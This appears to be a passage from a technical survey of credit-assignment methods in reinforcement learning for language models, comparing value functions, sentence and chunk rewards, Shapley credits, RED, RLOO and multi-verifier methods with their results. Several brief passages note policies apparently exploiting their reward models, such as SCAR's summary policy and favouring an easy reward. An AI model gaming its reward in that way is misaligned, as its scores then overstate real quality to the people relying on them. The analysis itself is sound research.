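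Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the learned value function for DeepSeekMath 7B on a set of competition problems. They took the average reward over 256 endings as the true value, with a standard error of at most 0.03. The value function's predictions started out poor, and by the end of training about 65% were within 0.05 of the true value. Throughout training, 70% to 90% of the estimates made from nine endings were that close. The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, the value function gave its highest prediction to the best step little more often than chance.

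This value function looked well trained by a standard measure, since its predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes. A likely reason for the mismatch is that most of the variance lies between problems. Suppose the policy solves one problem 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, and each step changes those chances by a point or two. A network that always predicts 0.95 for the first problem and 0.05 for the second explains about 81% of the variance in outcomes, but gives good and bad steps the same value. Kazemnejad and colleagues did find that most steps barely change the chance of success. In one solution they show, a single step made the difference, and the policy always reached the right answer after it.

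The value function's errors grew towards the end of a solution, while the errors from sampling shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the network to rely on memorization. Sampling estimates become more accurate later because less of the solution is left to vary.

The training runs changed only the source of the values, so the comparison isolates the effect of better credit assignment. With sampled values, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time PPO took, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in about two-thirds of the time, even though each training iteration took up to five times as long for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. These were small models from 2024, and value functions may have improved since then. There is still reason to test both overall predictions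 and comparisons between steps, because a value function can be good at the first and useless for the second.

Sampling would also work with a reward model trained on human preferences, which would then score only complete responses, as it was trained to do. However, it requires generating far more text. For a response of 500 tokens in 20 equal sentences, sampling nine endings from the start of each sentence would generate about 47,000 tokens, or 95 times the length of the response.

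### Estimating the value from a known solution

Ielanskyi and colleagues designed RREDCoT to estimate the value of each chunk of a reasoning trace without generating new endings. The method first splits the trace at simple markers such as line breaks. It then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring chunks with the lowest combined entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy was about its next tokens, until a set number of chunks remains, such as 40. The remaining boundaries tend to separate stretches where the text could have gone in several directions. High entropy is an imperfect guide to such stretches, because the policy may only be choosing between synonyms.

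The estimate then relies on a reference answer $y^*$ and a reference solution $u^*$, which many mathematics datasets provide. If $s_i$ is the problem and the reasoning up to the end of chunk $i$, the credit for the chunk before rescaling is

$$c_i = \big[p(y^*\mid s_i) - p(y^*\mid s_{i-1})\big] + \big[p(u^*\mid s_i) - p(u^*\mid s_{i-1})\big]$$

The first bracketed term is the change in the probability that the policy would give the right answer if it stopped reasoning at that point. The second is the change in the probability that it would go on to write the reference solution, a proxy for the value of further reasoning. The policy can calculate both from existing text.

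Ielanskyi and colleagues note that the estimate is too low whenever the policy could also succeed in other ways, because it counts only success through the reference solution. This bias can change from chunk to chunk, so the subtraction doesn't always cancel it. Suppose a problem has an algebraic and a geometric solution, and the reference is algebraic. A chunk that begins a promising geometric proof may raise the chance of a right answer and still get negative credit, because it makes the algebraic solution less likely. The researchers expect such cases to be rare in mathematics, but concede that when a problem has several different solutions, the estimates could even be "nonsensical".

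The RREDCoT paper compares the method's credits with three other measures on 500 mathematical problems. The first samples 20 endings at each chunk boundary, the second is a form of leaving one chunk out, and the third uses gradients to measure how sensitive the policy's later text is to each chunk. RREDCoT's credits were closest to the sampled values, especially late in the trace. The leave-one-out and gradient results correlated highly with each other. Sampling took about 80 GPU-hours, compared with 0.5 for leaving one out and about 0.3 each for RREDCoT and the gradient method.

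Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that a measure that ignores the correct solution will pick up influences unrelated to reaching it. This is convincing for the measures they tested. But their leave-one-out score is the change in the probability of the later text when a chunk is missing, not the change in reward, so we can't infer how the reward-based leave-one-out credits used for responses would compare. The sampled values were also imperfect, because 20 endings leave a standard error of up to 0.11 and the length limit cut off some endings that would have reached the right answer.

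In training, RREDCoT needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as GRPO. It did better on four of five mathematical test sets, but on each of the three from the AIME competition, which have 30 problems each, the difference was fewer than two problems. The two methods also used different learning rates, each chosen to suit the method. The theory requires the shares of the reward to add up to 1, but in this run the researchers scaled them so that their absolute values added up to 1, which allows shares such as 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2, whose sum is only 0.6.

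The method needs a reference solution. A request for advice or a story has no single text that most good responses would resemble, so the probability of any one reference would be a poor measure of a chunk's value.

### A reward model made of sentence scores

Another option is to build the division into the reward model. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, use a separate program to divide the response into sentences and insert a special token after each one. The reward model produces a score at each of these tokens, and a sentence's reward $\hat r_i$ is the change in score since the previous sentence. The score for the whole response is a weighted sum:

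$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,\hat r_i$$

If the sentence weights were all equal, the intermediate scores would cancel and leave an ordinary response-level reward model. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate the weights using attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text affects another in a language model. The network derives one vector from the whole response and one from the text up to the end of each sentence. The better a sentence's vector matches the vector for the whole response, the larger its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The model trains on ordinary comparisons of complete responses, so people don't have to score individual sentences.

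On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher, the sentence-level model averaged 80.7% accuracy. With equal weights, which effectively make it a response-level model, it averaged 78.0%. Qiu and colleagues report this gain of 2.7 percentage points as 2.7%. About two-thirds of the gain comes from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 81.8% to 88.9%, while accuracy on safety hardly changed. The attention weights seem to matter more than the differences between scores, since accuracy was still 79.8% when the researchers kept the weights but used the raw score at the end of each sentence.

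A weighted sum of sentence rewards isn't truly additive, because both the rewards and the weights depend on context. The reward $\hat r_i$ can change with the earlier text, and the weight $w_i$ can change with any part of the response. Suppose sentences A and B have rewards of 2 and 1 and equal weights, so the response scores 1.5. We then add a neutral sentence C.

| | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
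| Reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Weights without C | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1.5 |
| Weights with C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Sentence C has a reward of 0, but it lowers the score by 0.4 because it takes weight from A and B. Qiu and colleagues update each token with the weighted rewards from its own sentence onwards and drop those of earlier sentences, which is safe only if later text can't change the earlier weighted rewards. The whole loss of 0.4 caused by C appears in the weighted rewards for A and B, so the update for C would leave it out.

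The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more general form of segment rewards, in which each segment's score is a function of the prompt, the segment and the full response. The total reward is again the sum of the scores. Any reward can be written this way, because each score can depend on the whole response.

Qiu and colleagues also trained policies on sentence rewards, computed as differences between scores from an ordinary response-level reward model, and concluded that such rewards are inaccurate. Their 3-billion-parameter sentence-reward policy beat its starting model in 54.9% of comparisons, against 71.6% for a policy trained on the usual single score. But the sentence-reward policy's responses were less than half as long, and after a correction for length its win rate was slightly higher, at 57.9% against 56.0%. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, sentence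 rewards also did better on the length-corrected measure and on a second benchmark.

Inaccurate intermediate scores may harm this kind of training less than one would expect. If the sentence rewards are unweighted, the rewards from a given sentence onwards add up to the final score minus the score just before that sentence. That earlier score depends only on the preceding text, so it acts as a baseline, and errors in it only add noise.

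### Replacing two sentences

None of these methods shows whether a reward model's scores are additive. A replacement test would. It takes a response with sentences A and B, writes an alternative for each, A′ and B′, and scores all four combinations. The interaction is

$$R(AB) - R(A'B) - R(AB') + R(A'B')$$

This test for additivity is the same as the earlier one, except that it replaces parts of the response instead of deleting them. If all the replacements are ordinary sentences, the reward model never scores a text with parts missing.

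For example, a response about keeping basil fresh might tell the reader to stand the stems in a glass of water (A) and change the water every two days (B). The alternatives are to wrap the basil in a damp towel (A′) and re-dampen the towel every two days (B′). Suppose the scores are as follows.

| | B: change the water | B′: dampen the towel |
|---|---|---|
| A: glass of water | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| A′: damp towel | 0.4 | 1.9 |

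Replacing sentence A alone lowers the reward by 1.6, and replacing sentence B alone lowers it by 1.7. Replacing both lowers it by only 0.1, whereas an additive reward would fall by 3.3. The interaction is therefore 3.2. A test that changed one sentence at a time would have made both look indispensable.

A useful test would also need to control for wording. Reward models can react to phrasing, so some interaction will appear even between unrelated sentences. If rewording a sentence without changing its meaning typically moves a score by 0.3, an interaction calculated from four scores with independent errors of that size will typically be off by 0.6. Scoring paraphrases would show how large this effect is. Testing every pair in a response of 20 sentences, with one alternative for each sentence, takes only 211 scores. Finding no interaction in any pair still wouldn't rule out interactions among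 three or more sentences. Swapping two sentences is a simpler check, since a reward that depends only on separate sentence scores would stay the same.

A brief search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured additivity in a reward model this way. One of the two closest, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), altered the input to reward models by changing numbers, shuffling or cutting the question, and removing the first, last or all steps of a solution. Scores changed significantly when steps were missing, which shows that the steps affect the score, but measuring an interaction would require removing two parts separately and then together.

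*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored single tokens as complete responses to prompts, such as a question about the greatest thing. Reward models were more sensitive to differences among words whose sentiment matched the prompt's framing, so the same word can score differently under different prompts. This is compatible with an additive reward, which allows chunk scores to depend on the prompt. One-token responses also can't show whether chunks interact.

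Even a clear result would describe only the reward model. Suppose a response recommends a medicine in its first paragraph and warns against it in its last. A reward model that fails to connect the two paragraphs might give an interaction of zero, while a reader would object strongly to the contradiction. Using that model's chunk scores would look mathematically sound but still train the policy to write contradictory advice. A reward model can also give a nonzero interaction between two phrases that readers would value separately, if the phrases often occur together in preferred responses and the model has learned to favour the combination.

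Two comparisons among the same four texts could measure the interaction in people's judgments, because the formula above equals the lead of AB over A′B minus the lead of AB′ over A′B′. A reward model with the scores in the basil example predicts that 83% of people will prefer AB to A′B and 17% will prefer AB′ to A′B′. Suppose the actual figures are 75% and 40%. Converting them back into score differences gives 1.10 and −0.41, so the interaction for people is about 1.5, less than half that of the reward model. With 100 judgments per comparison, the standard error is about 0.3, small enough to detect this gap. Reducing it to 0.1 to detect weak interactions would take about 950 judgments per comparison for a single pair of sentences.

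## Training experiments with human-preference rewards

Chunk scores can misjudge parts of a response and still help to train a policy, because training averages over many responses. Several groups have tested this by training the same language model twice on the same prompts, once with a single preference score for the whole response and once with a score for each chunk. A better result with chunk scores doesn't prove that the scores were right. Dividing a reward also changes how strong and how noisy the signal is at each token, and how fast the policy moves away from its starting point, and any of these changes could produce a gain.

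### Credits from attention and from partial scores

An early method, from Chan, Sun and colleagues' *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), divides the final score among tokens in proportion to their attention weights in the reward model's last layer, which the model computes anyway. Cao and colleagues point out that these weights are never negative, so they cannot mark a phrase that makes the response worse. In their example, much of the credit also goes to the final full stop. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues first train a model with DPO, then use its implied token rewards in PPO. This method, RTO, needs an extra training stage. T-REG also works with DPO, but its token rewards serve only as an additional training term.

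RED needs no extra model, since it credits each token with the change it makes in the reward model's output. Li and colleagues tested it with three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, on question answering and the Reddit summaries. GPT-4 ranked the responses in Nectar, the question-answering dataset, so a reward model trained on it learns GPT-4's preferences rather than people's. GPT-4 also judged the trained policies.

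| Task and base model | Reward with PPO | Reward with PPO and RED | GPT-4 prefers RED | GPT-4 prefers PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA 7B | 1.455 | 3.475 | 33.0% | 19.5% |
| Questions, Llama 3 8B | 3.965 | 5.625 | 41.0% | 29.0% |
| Summaries, LLaMA 7B | 0.218 | 0.222 | 51.5% | 43.5% |
| Summaries, Llama 3 8B | 1.883 | 1.986 | 51.5% | 46.0% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. With Qwen2.5 7B, RED raised the reward from 4.155 to 4.504 on questions and from 0.623 to 1.668 on summaries. GPT-4's percentages come in steps of half a point, so each comparison probably used about 200 prompts. With that many prompts, RED's leads are two to three standard errors above zero on questions but about one on summaries.

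Human judges also favoured RED. Twenty people each answered ten questions about which response was best, and could choose more than one. For answers to questions, they chose RED's 42% of the time and PPO's 23.5%. For summaries, they chose RED's 46.5% of the time and PPO's 36.5%.

In the same experiments, attention-based credit lowered PPO's reward on questions from 1.455 to −0.428 with LLaMA and from 3.965 to 2.482 with Llama 3. The Llama 3 result was slightly below the 2.513 that the model scored before reinforcement learning. So credits that add up to the full reward can still make training worse than leaving the whole reward at the end of the response.

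### What RED changes inside PPO

Let $V_t$ be the value function's prediction just before token $t$, and let $r_t$ be the reward for that token. PPO computes the advantage from the gaps between successive predictions. Leaving out the KL penalty,

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Now let $\Phi_t$ be the reward model's output on the same unfinished text. RED sets $r_t = \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$, so

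$$\delta_t = (V_{t+1} + \Phi_{t+1}) - (V_t + \Phi_t)$$

After the last token, $V$ is zero and $\Phi$ is the final reward. Ordinary PPO would compute the same numbers if its value function predicted $V+\Phi$ for unfinished text. RED is therefore equivalent to leaving the reward at the end and adding the reward model's partial score to the value estimate.

Li and colleagues prove that RED does not change the advantages if the value function is exact. Any real gain from RED must therefore come from how it affects errors in the value function. Learned value functions can be poor at distinguishing good next steps from bad ones, which leaves plenty of room for such gains.

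The setting $\lambda$ makes these errors more important. Suppose the value function predicts the same number throughout a response. With a single reward at the end, only the last token has a nonzero $\delta$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the value Li and colleagues used, a token 100 places earlier receives $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of that $\delta$. Dividing the reward evenly over a 200-token response would give the middle token a signal of about 10% of the reward. Spreading the reward can therefore strengthen the signal at early tokens even if it carries no information about which tokens mattered.

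Li and colleagues tested how accurate the credits need to be by adding random noise to each token's reward. They subtracted the total noise at the last token to keep the response's total reward the same. RED still beat ordinary PPO when the noise was as large as the normal variation among a response's token rewards. This noise doesn't depend on which token the policy chose, so it averages out over many responses. Because the noisy credits still had a correlation of about 0.71 with the originals, the test shows that rough credits can be good enough, but not that any credits would work.

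Li and colleagues also tested adding back the prompt's own score, which RED's credits leave out. They spread it evenly over the tokens so that the credits added up to the full reward. In theory, this does not change the best policy, but the test reward fell from 3.475 to 2.772, a drop about a third as large as RED's whole gain over PPO. On the training prompts, the two versions scored almost the same, at 3.345 and 3.339. The results tables don't show the spread over repeated training runs, so either gap could be partly due to chance.

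The researchers also asked 20 people whether the token rewards highlighted the most important words, and the participants judged 97% of the sets of rewards reasonable. The participants did not see shuffled or evenly divided rewards for comparison, and might have accepted many of those too.

### Shapley credits and an even split

An even split is a useful control because it gives every token some reward without identifying the important ones. Cao and colleagues included one in their tests of SCAR, which uses Shapley values as credits.

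SCAR avoids scoring every subset of chunks by using an approximation called the Owen value, which arranges the chunks in groups. To estimate a chunk's credit, it tries different combinations within that chunk's group but includes or removes each of the other groups as a whole. For example, suppose a response has two sentences with three phrases each. For one phrase, there are four combinations of the other two phrases in its sentence, and the other sentence is either present or absent, which makes eight combinations instead of the 32 that the exact calculation needs. The difference grows with more chunks, because the number of scores increases with the square of the number of chunks rather than exponentially.

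SCAR also limits the number of chunks. It can treat each token as a chunk in very short responses, each phrase found by a grammatical parser in medium-length ones, and each sentence in long ones. On Reddit summaries, scoring tokens produced less reward per GPU-hour than attention-based credit, while scoring phrases produced more than the baselines. The compute comparison shows only one run for each method.

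Cao and colleagues trained three policies with PPO. GPT-2 small completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Pythia 1B summarized Reddit posts, and OpenLLaMA 7B answered prompts from a dialogue dataset. The table shows average rewards over five random seeds.

| Task | Single reward at the end | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
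| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

The even split achieved about a third of SCAR's gain on film reviews and almost none of it on summaries, and it made dialogue worse. Putting reward near every token therefore explains only part of the gains, and SCAR's credits seem to contain useful information about what the reward model scores highly. The spreads are surprisingly small for separate reinforcement learning runs, especially on dialogue, so they may understate how much the results would vary.

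On summaries, SCAR's advantage over ordinary training was much larger by the reward model's scores than by a separate judge's choices. The reward model scored SCAR's summaries 2.75 points higher. If that lead were the same for every prompt, the reward model would predict that people prefer SCAR's summaries 94% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro chose them 61.2% of the time. The two measures were closer on dialogue, where SCAR's lead of 0.38 points corresponds to 59% and GPT-4 Turbo chose its responses 56.3% of the time. The policy trained on summaries may therefore have learned to exploit its reward model, which matched the human choice on about 74% of validation pairs.

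In one example, sentence structure complicates these credits. The prompt "While some scenes were" sets up a concession, and the policy continued with "initially disturbing to sit through" before praising the film. SCAR gave the concession negative credit and gave "moving" the largest positive credit. These credits correctly reflect how the words affect the classifier's score, but training on the negative ones could make the policy worse at writing the first half of such a sentence.

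Cao and colleagues also state a theorem that Shapley rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The total reward is the same, apart from the score of an empty response, but PPO's updates leave out a chunk's effect on the Shapley values of earlier chunks.

### Training a reward model on chunks

RED and SCAR both get each chunk's credit from a reward model trained on complete responses. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, train a new reward model to score chunks, using only ordinary comparisons of complete responses. They argue that tokens are too small to judge, because a token can be a fragment of a word whose meaning depends on what comes next.

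Like RREDCoT, their method uses entropy to decide where to cut. The entropy of the starting model's prediction for the next token is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$. A new chunk starts wherever the entropy exceeds a cutoff, usually 1.75. With natural logarithms, this is the entropy of a choice among about six equally likely tokens. For example, after "the Four Noble" in an answer about Buddhism, the model would be almost certain that "Truths" comes next, so the phrase would stay together. After "Buddhism emphasizes", many continuations are plausible, and a new chunk would probably start.

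The reward model scores each chunk using the prompt and the text up to the end of the chunk. Let $\bar r(x,y)$ be the average of a response's chunk scores. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\bar r(x,y_{+}) - \bar r(x,y_{-})\big)$$

so that the preferred response gets the higher average. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at examples in their data, and they warn that other datasets may need a different way to combine the scores.

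PPO, however, maximises the sum of the chunk rewards. Suppose response A has four chunks with a score of 1 each, and response B has the same four plus four more with a score of 0.5 each. A has the higher average, 1 against 0.75, but B has the higher sum, 6 against 4. Subtracting a typical chunk score of 0.8 from each chunk puts A ahead again, with a sum of 0.8 against −0.4 for B.

Yin and colleagues normalise each chunk's reward according to how far into the response the chunk occurs. They fit one curve to the average score at each relative position and another to the standard deviation, and use both to rescale the reward. They then divide each chunk's reward evenly among its tokens.

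The experiments tested the method on three models, two with 3.8 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Each type of reward had its own reward model. Each cell in the table gives win rates on two benchmarks with automatic judges, first AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for response length, and then Arena-Hard.

| Reward for each | Phi-3 mini | Phi-3.1 mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9%, 25.1% | 14.9%, 14.5% | 16.3%, 10.4% |
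| Whole response | 27.1%, 31.3% | 19.4%, 19.5% | 21.2%, 18.7% |
| Token | 27.8%, 27.2% | 22.5%, 23.2% | 23.8%, 26.0% |
| Chunk | 31.1%, 34.0% | 26.2%, 28.5% | 25.1%, 30.4% |

Chunk rewards did best in every column. Some of their leads over token rewards are small, such as 1.3 points for Llama 3 on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, and Yin and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs. The lead over whole-response rewards is more convincing, particularly the 11.7 points for Llama 3 on Arena-Hard.

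Two further runs with Phi-3 mini help separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of where the reward is placed. In the first, Yin and colleagues used the chunk reward model but gave the policy only the average score, at the end of the response. The AlpacaEval win rate was 27.2%, about the same as with an ordinary reward model, so the gain doesn't seem to come from better judgment of whole responses. In the second, they used an ordinary reward model to score the chunks, and the win rate fell to 14.4%, below its level before training.

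This failure seems to contradict RED's success with an ordinary reward model's scores for partial responses. RED may work because it uses changes in score, whereas adding up raw scores counts the merit of early chunks more than once, as adding up Q-values does. Raw scores can also encourage early stopping, because an ordinary reward model's scores before the end are often negative and each extra chunk could lower the total. This would fit the drop in average response length from 1,473 characters before training to 691.

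The normalisation had a larger effect than the choice between chunks and whole responses. Whole-response rewards achieved an AlpacaEval win rate of 27.1%. Chunk rewards achieved only 17.3% to 20.3% with no normalisation, or with constants computed from all chunks or only the last ones. Leaving each chunk's reward on one token gave 26.0%, and repeating it at every token gave 26.3%. The version with one reward per chunk did best on Arena-Hard, at 39.1%, but wrote longer responses. A single constant would have been enough in the example with responses A and B, so the dependence on position must matter for some other reason. Yin and colleagues suggest that chunk rewards follow a pattern set by the structure of a response.

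Because the chunk scores can depend on earlier text, the reward model can give repeated sentences lower scores. A model that scored each sentence in isolation would have to give every copy the same score. One response to a question about earthquakes repeated its last sentence several times. The chunk reward model gave the repetitions low scores, while a token-level reward model still gave high scores to some of their words.

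### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen and colleagues argue against assigning credit to the smallest possible parts of a response. People judge whether a claim is correct, an instruction is followed or a tone is suitable, and a comparison of whole responses is already a noisy record of those judgments. Splitting the reward into very small pieces can therefore amplify the noise.

Suppose small changes in wording typically move the reward model's score by 0.3 for no good reason. If a ten-word sentence really adds 1 to the score, one measurement of its credit would typically be off by 0.3. If each word really adds 0.1, measuring the words separately could give each one an error three times its credit. If the ten errors are independent, adding them up would put the sentence's total off by about 0.95.

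Averaging over responses can remove random errors, but not a consistent bias in the reward model. If the reward model always scores responses higher for containing the word "certainly", token credits place the extra reward directly on that word, and the policy learns to use it faster than it would from a single score for the whole response.

S2T-RLHF first divides the reward among sentences and then makes a limited adjustment for each token. To estimate a sentence's influence, Chen and colleagues make up to three versions of it, each with one word deleted. They measure how the reward and the sentence's vector representation change, then fit a vector $v_i$ that relates the two. The sentences' shares come from a rule based on Nash bargaining, a way for several parties to divide a joint gain. In the rule, $M$ contains the dot products of the influence vectors, and the method looks for positive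 numbers $\beta_i$ such that

$$(M\beta)_i = \frac{1}{\beta_i}$$

Each sentence's share is proportional to $(M\beta)_i$.

If the influence vectors are perpendicular, each sentence's share of the reward is proportional to the length of its vector. For example, two sentences whose vectors have lengths 3 and 1 get 75% and 25% of the reward. Reversing a vector doesn't change the shares, even though it means that the same edit has the opposite effect on the score, so a harmful sentence can get a large share of a positive reward. The shares also depend on how the reward model's score changes when single words are deleted, a kind of measurement that Chen and colleagues warn against because of noise.

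The S2T-RLHF experiments used dialogue prompts and a 2-billion-parameter reward model to train Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o mini judged the responses from S2T-RLHF better than those from ordinary RLHF in about 53% of comparisons and worse in 36.5%. Against SCAR, the figures were about 48% and 43%.

The ablations compared the full method with one version that divides the reward only among sentences and another that adjusts only tokens. The full method beat both, but which version came closer to it depended on the judge. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the full method beat the sentence version by 54.5% to 35.4% and the token version by about 49% to 42%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, it beat the sentence version by 49.5% to 44.6% and the token version by about 52% to 43.5%.

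The stability results also support the argument. Chen and colleagues report that token-only adjustment was more likely to become unstable early in training with aggressive learning rates and KL settings, and that some token-level methods collapsed at high learning rates. The sentence version was steadier and, early in training, got more reward while staying closer to the starting model. Averaged over three seeds, the full method had the least volatile training signals.

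Sentences may not be the best unit, however. In Yin and colleagues' experiments with Phi-3 mini, the model trained with sentence rewards had a length-corrected win rate of 25.6%, lower than the models trained with whole-response rewards or with rewards for chunks cut by entropy. Their splitter also cut at commas and colons, so many of these "sentences" were clauses. A moderate chunk size may help, but the two studies' results differ on where to cut.

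### The whole response as one action

All these methods look better if the comparison is with PPO and a single final reward, because PPO then relies on a value function that may be inaccurate. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian and colleagues avoided the value function by treating the whole response as one action, and this matched or beat PPO. One of their algorithms, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples $K$ responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each response's baseline:

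$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

Every token in response $i$ gets this advantage. For example, if four responses get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and the second has an advantage of 0 − 2/3 = −0.67. RLOO can therefore reduce noise without any information about which part of a response was good.

Li and colleagues tested RLOO with four responses per prompt, and their results are less favourable to it. With LLaMA on questions, the reward was −0.079 for RLOO and 1.455 for PPO, compared with −1.845 before reinforcement learning. On summaries, it was 0.202 for RLOO and 0.218 for PPO. But PPO had no clear advantage on questions when GPT-4 judged the responses. Against the starting model, RLOO won 36% of the time and lost 30.5%, while PPO won 33.5% and lost 31.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that RLOO depends more on the quality and diversity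 of the sampled responses.

Adding RED to RLOO should change nothing if RLOO treats the whole response as one action. RLOO would then sum the token credits before the update, which gives the final reward minus the prompt's score. Subtracting the average for the other responses to the same prompt cancels the prompt's score. In the experiments, however, the test reward on questions rose from −0.079 to 0.253 with RED, and GPT-4 preferred the version with RED by 52% to 31.5%. On the training prompts, the reward was lower with RED (0.298) than without it (1.264). These differences must come either from variation between runs or from applying the credits token by token, which would mean the method no longer treated the response as one action.

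An intermediate approach makes each action longer without dividing the reward. In *MA-RLHF* (2024), Chai, Sun and colleagues group tokens into "macro actions" to shorten the chain of decisions. Chen and colleagues object that the predefined groups may not fit the meaning of the text. Grouping can still strengthen the signal early in the response, though it adds no information about which words deserved credit. If PPO treated every five tokens as one step, a token 100 places before the end would be only 20 steps away, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ it would receive 36% of the last step's $\delta$ instead of 0.6%.

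Ahmadian and colleagues show that a simple response-level method can be a strong alternative to PPO, but they do not show that information about parts of a response is useless. Using no value function may work better than using a poor one but worse than using an accurate one. The VinePPO experiments support this, because more accurate values improved training.

### Better credit or a stronger signal

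Splitting the reward may have helped partly because it moved the policies further from the starting model. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, policies with higher rewards generally had higher KL divergence from that model, and RED's divergence rose sharply early in training. In Chen and colleagues' training curves, the full method drifted furthest and earned the most reward, followed by the token version, the sentence version and ordinary RLHF. In their summary over three seeds, however, the token version drifted more than the full method. A higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty might have moved the ordinary policy just as far. Cao and colleagues plotted reward against divergence on the film reviews, and SCAR earned more reward than ordinary training at the same divergence. This suggests that SCAR's credits made the policy's updates better directed as well as larger, although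 the policy was small and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward.

The even split also failed to match SCAR on all three tasks, which counts against the idea that any denser reward is enough. However, RED works in PPO only by changing the value estimate, and its gain persisted under heavy noise. The most likely explanation is that useful credits give the policy a better estimate, partway through a response, of the reward the response will receive. This reduces both noise and errors from the value function. If so, correct credit and lower variance are hard to separate, because an accurate estimate of the expected reward provides both.

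All of these credits can depend on the surrounding text, so none of this requires an additive reward. Better training with these credits is not evidence that each sentence adds a fixed amount to the reward.

A stronger control would shuffle the credits among the tokens of each response, keeping their total and spread the same. The main comparisons in these four studies don't include this control. If shuffled credits worked as well as the originals, the gain would come from the size or density of the signal. If the originals worked better at the same KL divergence, the positions of the credits would matter. A second control could leave the reward at the end and give PPO a more accurate value function, for example by averaging the rewards of sampled endings. If RED then added nothing, its partial scores would have helped only by substituting for that value function.

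## Training experiments with rewards that check one part of a response

Some rewards depend on only a small part of a response, whereas a judgment of overall quality can depend on every sentence. For example, a program might check only whether a database query runs or whether an opening tag is present. Researchers call such a program, or a model that does the same job, a verifier. Targeting credit at particular chunks should be most likely to work with these rewards, because they already depend on a particular place in the text.

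### Several rewards and one advantage

Training often uses several verifiers at once. A database query might earn one reward for the right format, another for running without an error and a third for returning the right result. Developers usually add the rewards and apply GRPO to the total. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show that this discards information. Suppose a group has two responses whose totals are either 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, although the better response passed one check in the first case and two in the second. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case. On AIME mathematics competition problems, it raised accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3%.

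GDPO still gives every token in a response the same advantage, so rewards for different parts can cancel. Suppose two responses pass the format check and fail the content check, while a third fails the format check and passes the content check. The normalised format rewards are +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15, and the content rewards are −0.58, −0.58 and +1.15. The two rewards add up to zero for every response, so the model learns nothing from this group. (Liu and colleagues use these same rewards as an example of GDPO keeping a signal, but that holds only before the two rewards are added.) If the format reward went only to the tags and the content reward only to the query, the model could learn from all three responses.

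A total reward can be non-additive even when it comes from separate verifiers. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the policy often concentrates on the easy one, however the two are weighted. One remedy is to count the easy reward only if the harder one reaches a threshold, which deliberately makes the value of the easy part depend on the rest of the response. Suppose a right answer earns 1, and the right format earns another 1 only when the answer is right. A response with both earns 2, one with only the right answer earns 1, and one with only the right format or neither earns 0, so the interaction between answer and format is 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1.

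### Replaying a response to find the relevant tokens

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, use each verifier's information to decide which tokens should receive its reward. Their method, MRTPO, expresses each verifier's information as a short text. For database queries, one text describes the required format, another reports any error the query caused, and the third gives a reference query.

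MRTPO then runs the policy over the finished response with all the texts added to the prompt, and again with one text left out. The policy writes nothing new. It only calculates the probabilities of the possible next tokens at each position. The relevance of the token at position $t$ to reward $k$ is

$$q_{k,t} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{JS}\big(p_t^{\text{all}},\, p_t^{\text{without } k}\big)}{\ln 2}}$$

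where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The score is 0 if leaving out the text changes nothing, and it can't exceed 1. Zhai and colleagues keep the other texts in both prompts because comparing one text with none would also measure the effect of simply making the prompt longer. When the verifier checks an instruction that is already in the prompt, they remove that instruction for the second pass.

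In one example, a query refers to a table called "telefone", but the database has no such table and the reference uses "phone". The replay puts the penalties for the failed query mainly on "telefone" and the selected columns, and the credit for the correct format on the tags.

The relevance scores become weights:

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

Here $\bar q_k$ is the average relevance in the response, and $\beta$ is 0.5 in the main experiments, which gives a token with average relevance a weight of 1, one with five times the average a weight of 3, and an irrelevant one a weight of 0.5. MRTPO multiplies each reward's GDPO advantage by these weights and adds the results at each token.

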